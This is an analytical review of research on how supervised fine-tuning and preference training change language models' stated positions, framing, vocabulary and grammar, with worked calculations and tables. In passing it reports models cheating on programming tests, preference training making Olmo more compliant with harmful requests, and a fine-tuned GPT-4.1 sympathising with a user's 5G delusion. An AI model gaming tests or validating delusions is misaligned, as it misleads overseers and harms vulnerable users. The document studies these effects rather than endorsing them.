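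On all three topics, PPO raised support more when trained on UltraFeedback, whose preference pairs hardly differed in position, than on the synthetic pairs that Bhatia and colleagues designed to differ. Differences in position within the pairs cannot explain this. A reward model that favours some wording, or favours direct answers, could explain it, because PPO can then shift positions even if the reward model has not learned to prefer one. Another possible explanation is that PPO trained for longer on UltraFeedback, which has more than six times as many pairs. The shifts came close to their peak about a fifth of the way through that run, but by a rough count that is still more training than the whole run on synthetic pairs. Bhatia and colleagues did not run PPO on equal numbers of each kind of pair, which would separate the two explanations.

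In the paper, PPO's small effect in the synthetic runs is taken as a sign that its penalty for moving away from the starting model holds positions in place. But part of the difference between the methods may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. PPO also moved positions much further after SFT on Alpaca, raising the model's opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54 when the chosen answers opposed them. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, and at least one set must be a mistake.

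Their claim that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO leads to less drift, because the model stays closer to its starting point, also needs checking. The usual account is the reverse, and the formulas support it. The one-point lead that takes a 22,000-fold rise in odds at a $\beta$ of 0.1 takes only about a sevenfold rise at 0.5, so a smaller $\beta$ both allows and requires a larger departure from the starting model. For PPO, Bhatia and colleagues report larger drift with a smaller $\beta$.

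The researchers' DPO runs may still have behaved as they describe. $\beta$ also multiplies the size of DPO's early updates, so a small $\beta$ could make the model change more slowly in a run that stops well before the optimum. But optimizers such as Adam, which the researchers used in their SFT and PPO runs, rescale the updates and remove much of this effect. Their remark is therefore not a good reason to lower $\beta$ to keep positions in place.

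### Later stages in Gemini and Olmo

Research on much larger models gives some support to the idea that SFT largely determines how a model behaves. For *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained and trained them on Gemini's SFT data. They compared these with the production models, which had also been through the later stages of training. To the researchers' surprise, the two kinds of model scored about the same on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, cheating on programming tasks and choices in ethical dilemmas, and they behaved similarly on 50,000 real user prompts.

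However, none of these tests measures positions on contested issues, and the comparison covers all the later training stages together. If preference training moved the model one way and reinforcement learning moved it back, the production model would look just like the SFT model. Google DeepMind also warns against applying the result to other model families.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 through every stage of its training, using 43,960 requests that each involve an implicit choice between two values. The paper lists 265 values, which it defines as general considerations that shape an answer, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. A judge model scored how far each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley-Terry model used these scores to rank the values. The ranking changed most during SFT and DPO and very little during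 the final reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

In Olmo, unlike in Gemini, preference training seems to have undone part of what SFT did. But values are not the same as stated positions. A model can give more weight to playfulness without changing its view of any issue, and in some answers that would be a change of emphasis, which is closer to framing.

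*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports the same rise and fall and finds that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing fewer requests. A model that refuses less will seem to care less about many safety-related values at once, because it had expressed them by refusing. This resembles the fall in neutral answers in the smaller Llama model. In both cases, the most visible effect of preference training may have been that the model answered more questions, and changes in the content of its opinions may have been secondary.

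Sun and colleagues could also predict much of the change without training a model. For each DPO pair, they took the difference between the model's activations on the chosen and rejected answers and measured how far it pointed in the direction of each value. The ranking of values by this measure correlated at 0.74 with their ranking by actual change. This supports the idea behind the value gap, that a model moves in the direction in which the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. However, the method may mostly have picked up the difference in refusals.

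One experiment in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points to a limit of that idea. Training the SFT version of Olmo with DPO on a dataset called HH-Harmless made it less safe, even though the dataset's chosen answers are safer than its rejected ones. The paper's explanation is that even the chosen answers were far less safe than the ones Olmo already gave. Training pulled the model towards something the chosen and rejected answers had in common, which should have cancelled out according to the cancellation argument.

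The same could happen with positions. If every pair in a preference dataset consisted of two enthusiastic answers in favour of dams, one better written than the other, the value gap would be zero. A model that normally stays neutral on dams might still start to support them, because both answers in every pair do. This effect may have contributed to the fall in neutral answers under DPO on UltraFeedback, though nobody has tested it. To find out whether a dataset will move positions, a developer should compare its answers with the model's own answers as well as with each other.

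Knowing which positions to check is also hard. Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, describes an analysis of its preference data that found changes few people would have thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, but also more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish. This is a change in what the model will write rather than in its opinions, but it shows why stable results on 11 chosen topics are weak evidence about all the others.

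### When training on wording moves positions

Side effects on other topics are the main threat to the cancellation argument, and the clearest examples come from SFT. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers leaned right or left, but were dry, academic and factually defensible, and mentioned no parties or politicians. Unlike preference training, SFT has no rejected answer, so nothing cancels, and every example directly raises the probability of the position it takes. The model's views on economics changed, as expected, but the change also spread surprisingly far beyond economics.

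On topics absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, training on right-leaning answers moved the model's average position 0.19 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and training on left-leaning answers moved it 0.17 to the left. GPT-4.1 itself did the scoring, but judges from other providers found nearly the same pattern. The effect was much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model, which shifted 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. The effect also weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift, while the right-leaning one kept a significant shift on only two of ten topics. Developers normally train on large mixtures, so the effect in practice may be smaller than in the main experiment.

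Three of their other datasets are more relevant to framing. For the most direct one, they rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of "a polished wellness publication", with a vocabulary of purity and contamination. The rewriting was meant to change the metaphors and tone but not the advice. After training on the rewritten answers, the model was less likely to challenge users who described dangerous delusions, and its average score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a new 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original GPT-4.1 firmly corrected the idea, while the fine-tuned model expressed sympathy and called the wish to take decisive action understandable.

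This is the best evidence so far that training on a framing can change positions. Training on the plain version of the food-safety answers, which serves as a comparison, made the model slightly more scientific on health questions, by 0.05 on a scale from scientific to credulous, while training on the rewritten version made it more credulous by 0.48. Some of that difference may reflect the tone itself, since a judge could mistake wellness language for a credulous opinion. The result on delusions is harder to attribute to tone, because failing to correct a false belief changes what the model tells the user.

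The second dataset was advertising copy for dietary supplements. Research supported every claim, but the copy emphasized the claims that favoured the product, an example of emphasis framing. Training on it lowered the pushback score to 0.59, about as much as the wellness language had. The remaining dataset gave workplace advice that recast individual complaints as structural problems and centred the affected employee's perspective. Training on it moved the model to the left on unrelated topics by 0.15, nearly as much as the left-leaning economics answers had. But the advice changed along with the framing, so it is impossible to tell which caused the shift.

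The shifts on other topics also became weaker when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone without changing their content. They suspect that the model infers a kind of person from the training answers and then writes as that person would on other subjects. An academic who defends free markets suggests a fuller set of opinions than a chatbot that lists the same arguments. If they are right, whether training on a framing also changes the model's stated positions depends on how strongly that framing is associated with a type of person, both by readers and in the texts the model learned from.

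These results give some support to the inseparability view, but they don't settle the matter for preference training. A more direct test, which no one appears to have published, would use the food-safety answers as preference pairs, with the wellness version chosen and the plain version rejected. Both versions give the same advice, so the advice would cancel in the DPO loss and the pairs would train only the framing. If the model still became less willing to correct delusions, then training a preference for wording would have changed its positions through shared weights.

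*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* suggests that the spread has limits. It reports that models trained on liberal or conservative conversations shifted less on questions further in meaning from the training data, although the training still affected a separate test of gender bias. In a related experiment, training models on documents presenting facts about subjects such as factory farming changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions but not to loosely related ones. If preference training behaves similarly, a model that learns to say "water resources" is more likely to change its position on dams than on abortion, so a check of its positions should begin with the topics where its wording has changed.

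## Whether preference training changes words and grammar

Instruct models differ noticeably from their base models in both vocabulary and grammar. Preference training's share of this difference is harder to determine, because most studies compare a base model with a finished assistant that has also gone through SFT. The few studies that examine each stage suggest that SFT causes much of the change in style and that preference training can add a good deal to it. But these studies mostly measure general style, and nobody appears to have counted, stage by stage, the words and constructions that matter most for framing.

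### The puzzle of "delve"

In 2023 and 2024, words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became common in scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, traced the change through 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They found 21 words that had spread since 2020 without an obvious cause such as a pandemic, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more often than people did in abstracts.

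Juzek and Ward then considered why ChatGPT uses these words so often. The words were far rarer in news text, Wikipedia and older abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so the model was probably not just reproducing its training data. They were also not especially common in any national variety of English the pair checked, which counts against a popular theory that they came from the English of the people who rate answers, many of whom live in countries such as Nigeria.

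A comparison of two versions of Llama 2 pointed to the later stages of training. Juzek and Ward measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to each version, using per-word entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. For the base model, the scores were about the same, at 1.62 for human abstracts and 1.63 for ChatGPT's. For the chat version, which had gone through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they were 1.05 and 0.89, so ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable. However, the score depends on the whole abstract, not just the 21 words.

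In a follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared the vocabulary of the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had both versions continue the first half of each. GPT-4o then removed repetitive loops and chatty remarks, which left more than two million words from each version. The table gives the frequency, in uses per million words, of some of the words that increased most.

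| Word | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

In a collection of this size, 0.6 uses per million is one or two uses, so the figure of about an 86-fold increase for "nuanced" is unreliable. But the instruct model used the word roughly a hundred times, which is too often to be chance. "Radar" is probably an accident of the sample. Several of the abstracts discussed radar, and the instruct model wrote about it in its continuations while the base model did not.

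The instruct model also moved away from human usage. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more frequent in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. Some of these words could affect framing more than others. For example, "underscore" marks a finding as important, while "firstly" only puts points in order.

### Do raters prefer these words?

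These differences could have arisen at any stage between the base model and the instruct model. To connect them to preference training, Juzek and Ward tested whether people doing a rater's job like the words the instruct model overuses. They reduced 50 real abstracts to keywords and had the instruct model write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They scored each new abstract by adding up, for every word in it, how much more often the instruct model used that word than the base model did. They discarded abstracts that contained the most notorious AI words, such as "realm" and "groundbreaking", because readers might have learned to dislike those words.

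From the rest, they chose 30 pairs with large differences in score. The richer abstracts scored an average of 7.2 and the plainer ones 1.7, and their average lengths were almost equal, at 105 and 104 words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and asked each to pick the abstract they preferred in 20 of the pairs.

The participants chose the richer abstract 52.4 percent of the time. This figure excludes 46.8 percent of the recruits, most of whom failed attention checks in which they were told to click a particular button. Others rated too few pairs or answered too quickly to have read the text. The exclusions left 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward note that such a high exclusion rate is in line with earlier online studies.

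They report that the preference is highly significant, but their analysis overstates the evidence. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although 213 people each supplied about 19 ratings on the same 30 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 0.524, and a very large test statistic, but that statistic tests whether the preference differs from zero. It should test for a difference from 0.5, the value expected if people had no preference. In the regression, 0.524 is only about 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, a gap that chance could easily produce.

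The results for "nuanced" also fit the hypothesis poorly. When the richer abstract in a pair contained this word, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the experiment, and suggest that the word may have stuck out. Something similar seems to have happened in their 2024 study, where an inconclusive rater experiment showed signs that participants had grown wary of abstracts that began by "delving" into a subject. Meta's raters may have worked before "nuanced" had a bad reputation, but the participants in this experiment, if anything, disliked the word that increased most in the instruct model.

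The experiment also may not isolate framing, because the abstracts in a pair may have differed in their claims as well as their wording. The model wrote both from the same keywords, but keywords leave much of the content unspecified. Juzek and Ward also acknowledge that sentence patterns typical of AI text could accompany the words and influence the choice.

### How a small preference can grow

Suppose, all the same, that the 52.4 percent is accurate. It seems too small to change how a model writes, but preference training can amplify it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4 percent chance of winning corresponds to a difference in reward of

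$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

At the optimum of preference training, this difference multiplies the odds of the favoured version by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. If $p$ is the share of answers written in the favoured way before training and $p'$ the share afterwards, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

The result depends heavily on $\beta$, the strength of the penalty. The table shows what happens to a way of writing that initially appears in 10 percent of answers.

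| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 43% |

So a preference that a rater would hardly notice could more than double the share of the favoured wording at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and more than quadruple it at 0.05. The calculation doesn't require raters to agree with one another or be aware of their preference, as long as they favour the same wording on average, over enough pairs for the training to pick it up.

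However, the calculation describes an idealized optimum, and real runs can stop well short of it. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a DPO run that used a $\beta$ of 0.1 but made only one pass through about 1,000 pairs in batches of 32, or roughly 30 updates.

The 52.4 percent is also uncertain. Given the regression's standard error, the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 55 percent. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the share after training could therefore range from 8 percent, a slight fall, to 50 percent.

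The preference also cannot be assigned to a single word, because participants compared whole abstracts that differed in many words. If ten words contributed equally to the reward difference of 0.096, each would contribute about 0.01, and training at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would raise the odds of each by only 10 percent. By the same formula, the 86-fold increase in "nuanced" would require raters to prefer answers containing it about 61 percent of the time, all else equal. Raters may have had such a strong preference, but this experiment provides no evidence of it. Amplification can therefore explain how a slight preference might visibly change style, but it does not yet explain the largest changes in vocabulary.

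Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, describe what may be a real case of amplification. They asked four models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, to write a story, and collected 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 percent of them. The same words were much rarer in Olmo 3's training data, appearing in 3.0 percent of the stories used for SFT, 8.0 percent of those used for DPO and 10.9 percent of those used for reinforcement learning.

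The gap between 8 and 88 percent probably exaggerates the amplification. Many stories in the training data are fan fiction about existing characters, so they are unlikely to include Elias or a lighthouse, while the test prompts left the subject open. Hamilton and Mimno also counted only the chosen story in each preference pair, so it is unclear whether these words were more common in the chosen stories than in the rejected ones.

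### Nouns, participles and passives

Word counts miss changes in grammar, which can affect a description even when the vocabulary is ordinary. In the most thorough comparison, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including academic articles, news, fiction and podcast transcripts. They asked six models to continue the first passage in the same style, then compared each continuation with the second human passage on 66 features of vocabulary, grammar and rhetoric, a list developed by the linguist Douglas Biber.

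The instruct models tended to write dense prose with many nouns. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. Its sentence "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows" contains two. It used nominalizations, such as "development" and "destruction", at 2.1 times the human rate, but agentless passives, such as "the forest was cleared", about half as often as people did. Nominalizations and agentless passives can both leave out who did something, so these figures do not show whether GPT-4o names agents more or less often overall.

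Reinhart and colleagues could not test a base version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released one. They did test base and instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The base models used most of the features at close to human rates, while the instruct models had a noun-heavy style similar to GPT-4o's. Size made little difference, and the larger instruct model was no closer to human writing than the smaller one.

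Simple classifiers could detect the difference. A type of logistic regression could tell the Llama base models' text from human text about 75 percent of the time, and it did much better on the instruct models. This suggests that further training of the base model makes its prose more distinctive, even though the models were given a sample of human writing and told to match its style.

The pattern also appears when models have no human text to continue. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) gave models only a description of what to write, such as the title and abstract of a paper whose introduction they had to produce. They tested seven instruct models, including newer ones from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, on five kinds of text: conversation, academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news. All seven used more participial clauses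 and nominalizations than people did in every kind of text, except for the two Qwen models in fiction. The models also used longer words than people did in all five kinds.

Nieth and colleagues suspect that post-training is responsible, partly because the writing of Apertus 70B, which was trained on about 4 million instructions, was usually closer to human writing than that of Llama 3.3 70B, which was trained on more than 10 million. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their pre-training data. The study excluded base models because they do not reliably follow instructions, and all seven models it tested had gone through both SFT and some kind of preference training. The study therefore extends the finding to more models but cannot show which stage is responsible.

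Even base models can write differently from humans. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 stylistic features. The 1-billion-parameter base version of Olmo diverged on 18 of them, and its instruct version diverged on 22. Some of an assistant's habits may therefore begin in pre-training, and later stages may only strengthen them.

### SFT or preference training?

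Juzek and Ward favour preference training as the explanation for the changes in vocabulary because no one has shown that SFT or the other steps contribute. But that is weak support, because few people had looked for such evidence. If another AI model wrote the example answers for SFT, the new model will learn that model's vocabulary directly. Reinhart and colleagues are more cautious. They use "instruction tuning" for the whole process, and say they cannot determine the cause more precisely because the developers have not published the details.

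Evidence from other languages has the same limitation. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) describes a study in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's writing with human text in 34 languages and found that the model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of them. If this habit came from preference training on mostly English data, we would expect the model to overuse translations of the words it overuses in English. But SFT on mostly English data could have the same effect.

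The direction of change also varies between developers. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) counted em dashes, which many people regard as a sign of AI writing. When asked for short essays, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 per 1,000 words and the instruct version used none. The base figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only four dashes, but two Llama instruct models also wrote about 40,000 words in Freeburg's other tests without one. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, while published human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg attributes the differences to RLHF, but uses the term for all of post-training. Whichever stage was responsible, post-training can evidently remove a habit as well as create one.

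Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base models and their instruct versions continue the same human texts at similar lengths, then ran the results through software that detects AI writing. One detector, Pangram, flagged 9.2 percent of the base models' continuations and 98.5 percent of the instruct models'. This result, too, combines the effects of SFT and preference training.

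Researchers need a checkpoint from each training stage to separate the stages' effects. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, taken before SFT, after SFT, after DPO and after the final reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint continued short stories from *The New Yorker* and two other collections. Li and colleagues then represented each text's style as a list of numbers, using a model trained to ignore content, and measured how far the continuations were from the human originals.

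For the *New Yorker* stories, the distance from human style rose from 0.25 in the base model to 0.41 after SFT and 0.53 after DPO. The range of styles across stories narrowed from six times the human range in the base model to slightly less than the human range after SFT and about half of it after DPO. Reinforcement learning then changed little.

The change from SFT to DPO is more informative here than the change from base to SFT, because the SFT and DPO checkpoints received identical prompts. The base model received only the opening of a story, while the later checkpoints received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue, so the change from base to SFT partly reflects the prompt. The change from SFT to DPO is the clearest evidence that preference training alters style beyond what SFT has already done, but it comes from a single model and from fiction, which usually has no stated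 position to hold fixed.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reaches a different result with another measure. It used one model's base version to calculate how surprising each token was in stories by another model. Compared with stories written before SFT, those by Zephyr, an open chat model, were 24.9 percent less surprising after SFT and 24.0 percent less surprising after DPO. For Olmo 2, the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 percent. SFT made the writing more predictable, and DPO did not add to this. But each family's stories also became increasingly familiar to that family's own trained model, and this continued through DPO. Preference training can apparently alter a model's particular habits while leaving the overall predictability of its prose unchanged.

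The training data matters as much as the training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Think and Instruct, through the same sequence of stages. In SFT, Think learned from long reasoning traces by only two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mix of sources. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table compares their results with those of the other two studies.

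| Measure | Base | SFT | DPO | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human style, Olmo 32B (Li and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Fall in surprise since base, Olmo 2 (*Is the Judge Its Twin?*) | 0% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| Variety of meaning kept, Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Variety of meaning kept, Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

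Think lost most of its variety during SFT and almost none during DPO, while Instruct lost a substantial part during each. One reason is that Think had little variety left when DPO began. A researcher who tested only Think might underestimate how much preference training reduces variety in Instruct.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that the models' wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied, while the meanings they expressed became less varied. This complicates the separation view, on which the wording changes while the content stays the same, but does not refute it, because the researchers measured how varied the words were and not which words the models favoured. A model could use a wide vocabulary and still replace most of its verbs with nominalizations.

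*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared Olmo 3's answers with those of Tülu 3, another open model with a checkpoint for each stage. Its 25 measures included word overlap, grammar, punctuation, headings and typical openings. Many of the differences in form between the models appeared during SFT. After DPO, their answers were closer in meaning, with the distance falling from 0.252 to 0.172, and shared more wording, but differed more in the richness of their vocabulary. By the end of training, the models also differed more in their use of headings and in how they opened and closed an answer.

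Preference training therefore strengthened some habits and weakened others rather than simply extending the changes from SFT, so those changes are a poor guide to what preference training will do. The results do not show whether either model moved towards a particular framing, because two models' wording can become more similar whether both adopt "river" or both adopt "water resources".

The stage-by-stage evidence is also a poor test of the theory about raters. Ettinger and colleagues designed Olmo 3's preference pairs mainly to improve the model's abilities, not to capture what people like. If DPO made its prose more formal, that may be because many of the chosen answers came from a large Qwen model that writes formally. The checkpoints can show that preference training changes style, but not that human raters' taste produced the vocabulary of ChatGPT or Llama.

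Open models do not always share the habits of commercial ones. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, attributes the overuse of "not X but Y" in English largely to promotional text in the training data and to preference training, but concedes that the role of preference training is an inference, with no base model for comparison. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the equivalent construction in Mandarin. Its 12 open checkpoints comprised base and SFT checkpoints from five model families and DPO checkpoints from two of them, Tülu 3 and Olmo 2. Human writers used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and models available through developers' APIs used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times, below the human rate.

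## When a change of wording is a change of framing

Most of the counts described so far cannot distinguish a change of style from a change of framing. If a model starts writing "delve" or calling rivers "natural resources", its vocabulary has changed either way, but only the second change seems to convey anything about the subject. Three tests help distinguish these cases if the stated position stays the same.

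1. The acceptance test: would both sides of a dispute accept either wording? If people who disagree about an issue would let either version stand, the difference is probably one of style.
2. The consistency test: does the change favour one party or consideration across many texts? A single instance may be chance, or simply the right word for that sentence.
3. The agency test: does the change alter who appears as acting or as acted upon?

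The agency test is not enough without the other two, because a sentence can omit the agent without changing the framing. "The samples were heated" leaves out the chemist, but nobody disputes who heated them, and scientific prose is usually written this way. "The protesters were shot" also leaves out the agent, but there the two sides may disagree about who fired.

### Four pairs of words

| Wordings | Would both sides accept either? | Does it favour a party or consideration? | Does it change who acts or is acted upon? |
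|---|---|---|---|
| "delve into" / "examine" | Yes | No | No |
| "illegal" / "undocumented" immigrants | No | Yes, one side of the immigration debate | Slightly |
| "livestock" / "animals" | Farmers probably, animal advocates often not | Yes, the animals' use to people | Individuals become a mass |
| "natural resources" / "forests and rivers" | Depends on the dispute | Yes, use by people | Implies a user |

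The word "delve" clearly doesn't frame an issue by itself, since a supporter and an opponent of the dam could both write that a report delves into the dam's costs. But if a model wrote "delved into" for one side's evidence and only "mentioned" for the other's, the contrast would be framing.

"Illegal" and "undocumented" immigrants are usually the same people, but neither side of the immigration debate readily accepts the other's term. "Illegal" presents a person as having broken the law, and "undocumented" as lacking papers that an official might have issued or refused. If a model switched from one term to the other in all its answers but kept the same views on deportation, that would be a clear case of framing drift.

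"Livestock" is a harder case because it covers only animals kept on farms. Someone writing about farm subsidies may need the word, and "farmed animals" is a fairer comparison than "animals". Many animal advocates would still object to "livestock" because it classes the animals as stock. It is also a mass noun, like "equipment", so a writer can say that "an animal" escaped from a lorry but not that "a livestock" did.

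The acceptance test gives different answers for "natural resources" depending on the dispute. Both sides in a dispute over a dam may accept the phrase. Even the International Union for Conservation of Nature has "and Natural Resources" in its full legal name. But in a dispute over whether rivers exist for people to use, one side would reject it. A model that adopted the phrase could therefore be even-handed about the dam while taking a side on the deeper question of what a river is, so anyone applying the test has to name the dispute first.

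### What "resource" presupposes

Calling a river a resource implies that somebody can use it for some purpose, and that it matters in this context for what it supplies. It also treats the river as an amount. A valley's "water resources" are a number of cubic metres a year, which leaves out a river's name, course and fish, and another source could in principle replace them. The word also raises the question of who should manage the river, and makes "nobody" sound like an odd answer.

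The same happens with animals and people. *Towards Addressing Anthropocentric Bias in Large Language Models* (Grasso, Locci and Di Caro, 2025) gives the example of calling fish "marine resources", which presents them mainly as a catch. "Human resources" describes workers as an input to an employer's plans, though workers also have plans of their own.

These implications are presuppositions, which a writer takes for granted without asserting. One sign of a presupposition is that it remains when the claim is reversed. "The region should develop its water resources" and "The region should not develop its water resources" are opposite positions, but both presuppose that the river is a resource. So does the question "Should the region develop its water resources?" By contrast, "Rivers are resources" asserts the idea, so a reader can simply disagree with it.

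A writer can call the river a resource and also sincerely say that it matters for its own sake, because something useful can matter in other ways too. An employer may believe that staff matter as people and still run a human resources department, and Kant's rule was against treating people *merely* as means. The writer's two statements would contradict each other only if "resource" meant "nothing but a resource".

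A model can still frame a river as a resource after saying that it matters for its own sake. Suppose a model answers, "The river has value in its own right. The region should develop its water resources in stages, serving households first and industry second." The model states a belief in the river's own value but bases its recommendation only on supply and demand. One way to check is to see whether the river's own value ever counts against a use, for example by limiting how much water the region takes. If it never does in a long series of answers, the stated value plays no part in the model's reasoning. In a single short answer, "water resources" may just be the normal technical term.

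### How models write about animals and nature

Grasso and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe chickens, to complete sentences such as "rivers are...", and to answer questions such as "What are animals for?" Each prompt had a neutral version, one asking for a human-centred viewpoint and one asking for a nature-centred viewpoint. From the answers, they compiled a glossary of 424 terms they judged human-centred. Overlap with this glossary was 37.1 percent for the neutral answers, 45.2 percent for the human-centred answers and 29.7 percent for the nature-centred ones.

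Grasso and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o has a strong human-centred bias is stronger than the figures support. The neutral score is almost exactly midway between the other two, so on this measure GPT-4o's default is no closer to the human-centred answers than to the nature-centred ones. The glossary also includes words such as "meat", "fur" and "skiing", which name topics as much as framings. For example, a description of a wolf can mention its fur without treating the fur as something for people to use. The question "What are animals for?" is also not really neutral, since it assumes that animals are for something.

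Grasso and Locci extended the work to Italian and German in *A Multilingual Investigation of Anthropocentrism in GPT-4o*. They report that human-centred framing appeared even in answers to nature-centred prompts, and that the pattern differed between languages. Translation may account for some of the difference. The English and Italian prompts specify an "ecocentric" viewpoint, in which nature has value in itself, but the German ones specify only an "ecological" perspective, which is compatible with managing a forest for timber.

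Vocabulary can also mislead in the other direction, because a model can learn to sound environmentally minded. Vallego, Tiernan and colleagues (2026), in *What Stories Do Language Models Tell About Nature?*, scored models' environmental writing on five dimensions, including who the text presents as acting and whether it leaves out harm to other species. Their automatic measures sometimes disagreed with overall judgements of the same writing, and they conclude that ecological vocabulary doesn't guarantee ecological reasoning. Their own model, Ecophora, scored 159 out of 160 in one assessment, but this is unsurprising because an ecological philosophy guided both Ecophora and the model that judged it.

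*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing wording with stated positions. The researchers gave seven models a questionnaire that measures speciesism, or discrimination on the basis of species, on a scale from 1 to 7. The models scored between 1.8 and 3.3, while a sample of Americans had averaged about 3.6. The researchers then asked four models from the same families to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating various animals. Euphemisms or other distancing language appeared in 53.8 percent of the continuations about pigs, cows or chickens and 22.2 percent of those about cats, dogs or dolphins.

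A model can thus express less speciesism than most people do and still soften its language about slaughter. But the models also took different positions on the two groups of animals. They refused about 95 percent of the prompts about cats, dogs and dolphins, but approved of or went along with 59 percent of those about farmed animals. Refusals describe less killing, so they have less to soften. A cleaner comparison would use only answers that object to the killing and check whether they describe it more softly for pigs than for dogs. One model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, objected to 71 percent of the prompts about farmed animals, so there should be enough answers to try this.

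### How the doer disappears

English has many ways to describe an act without saying who did it, and the passive is only the best known.

| Sentence | Names the doer? | Agentless passive? |
|---|---|---|
| A logging company cleared the forest. | Yes | No |
| The forest was cleared by a logging company. | Yes | No |
| The forest was cleared. | No | Yes |
| The forest shrank. | No | No |
| Deforestation continued. | No | No |
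| Deforestation threatens the valley's wildlife. | No | No |

Four of these sentences omit the company, but a count of agentless passives would find only one of them. "Deforestation" also leaves out more than the passive does. "The forest was cleared" refers to a particular forest, puts the clearing in the past, and can be followed by "by a logging company". "Deforestation" on its own specifies neither a forest nor a time. In the last sentence, the noun is the subject, so the process itself appears to threaten the wildlife.

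This is why a model can use fewer passives and still name fewer agents. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used about half as many agentless passives as people did, but 2.1 times as many nominalizations. Suppose a human text contains ten of each, and every one omits an agent, making 20 omissions. At GPT-4o's rates, the text would contain 5 agentless passives and 21 nominalizations, making 26 omissions, or 30 percent more. At these rates, the total rises whenever the human text has more than five nominalizations for every eleven agentless passives, a ratio that formal prose easily exceeds.

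The calculation overstates the effect, because many nominalizations don't hide who acted. "Happiness" isn't an action, "the company's clearance of the forest" names the company, and a text may have identified the company a sentence earlier. So a count of nominalizations can mislead too. The test should be whether a reader can tell from the text who acted.

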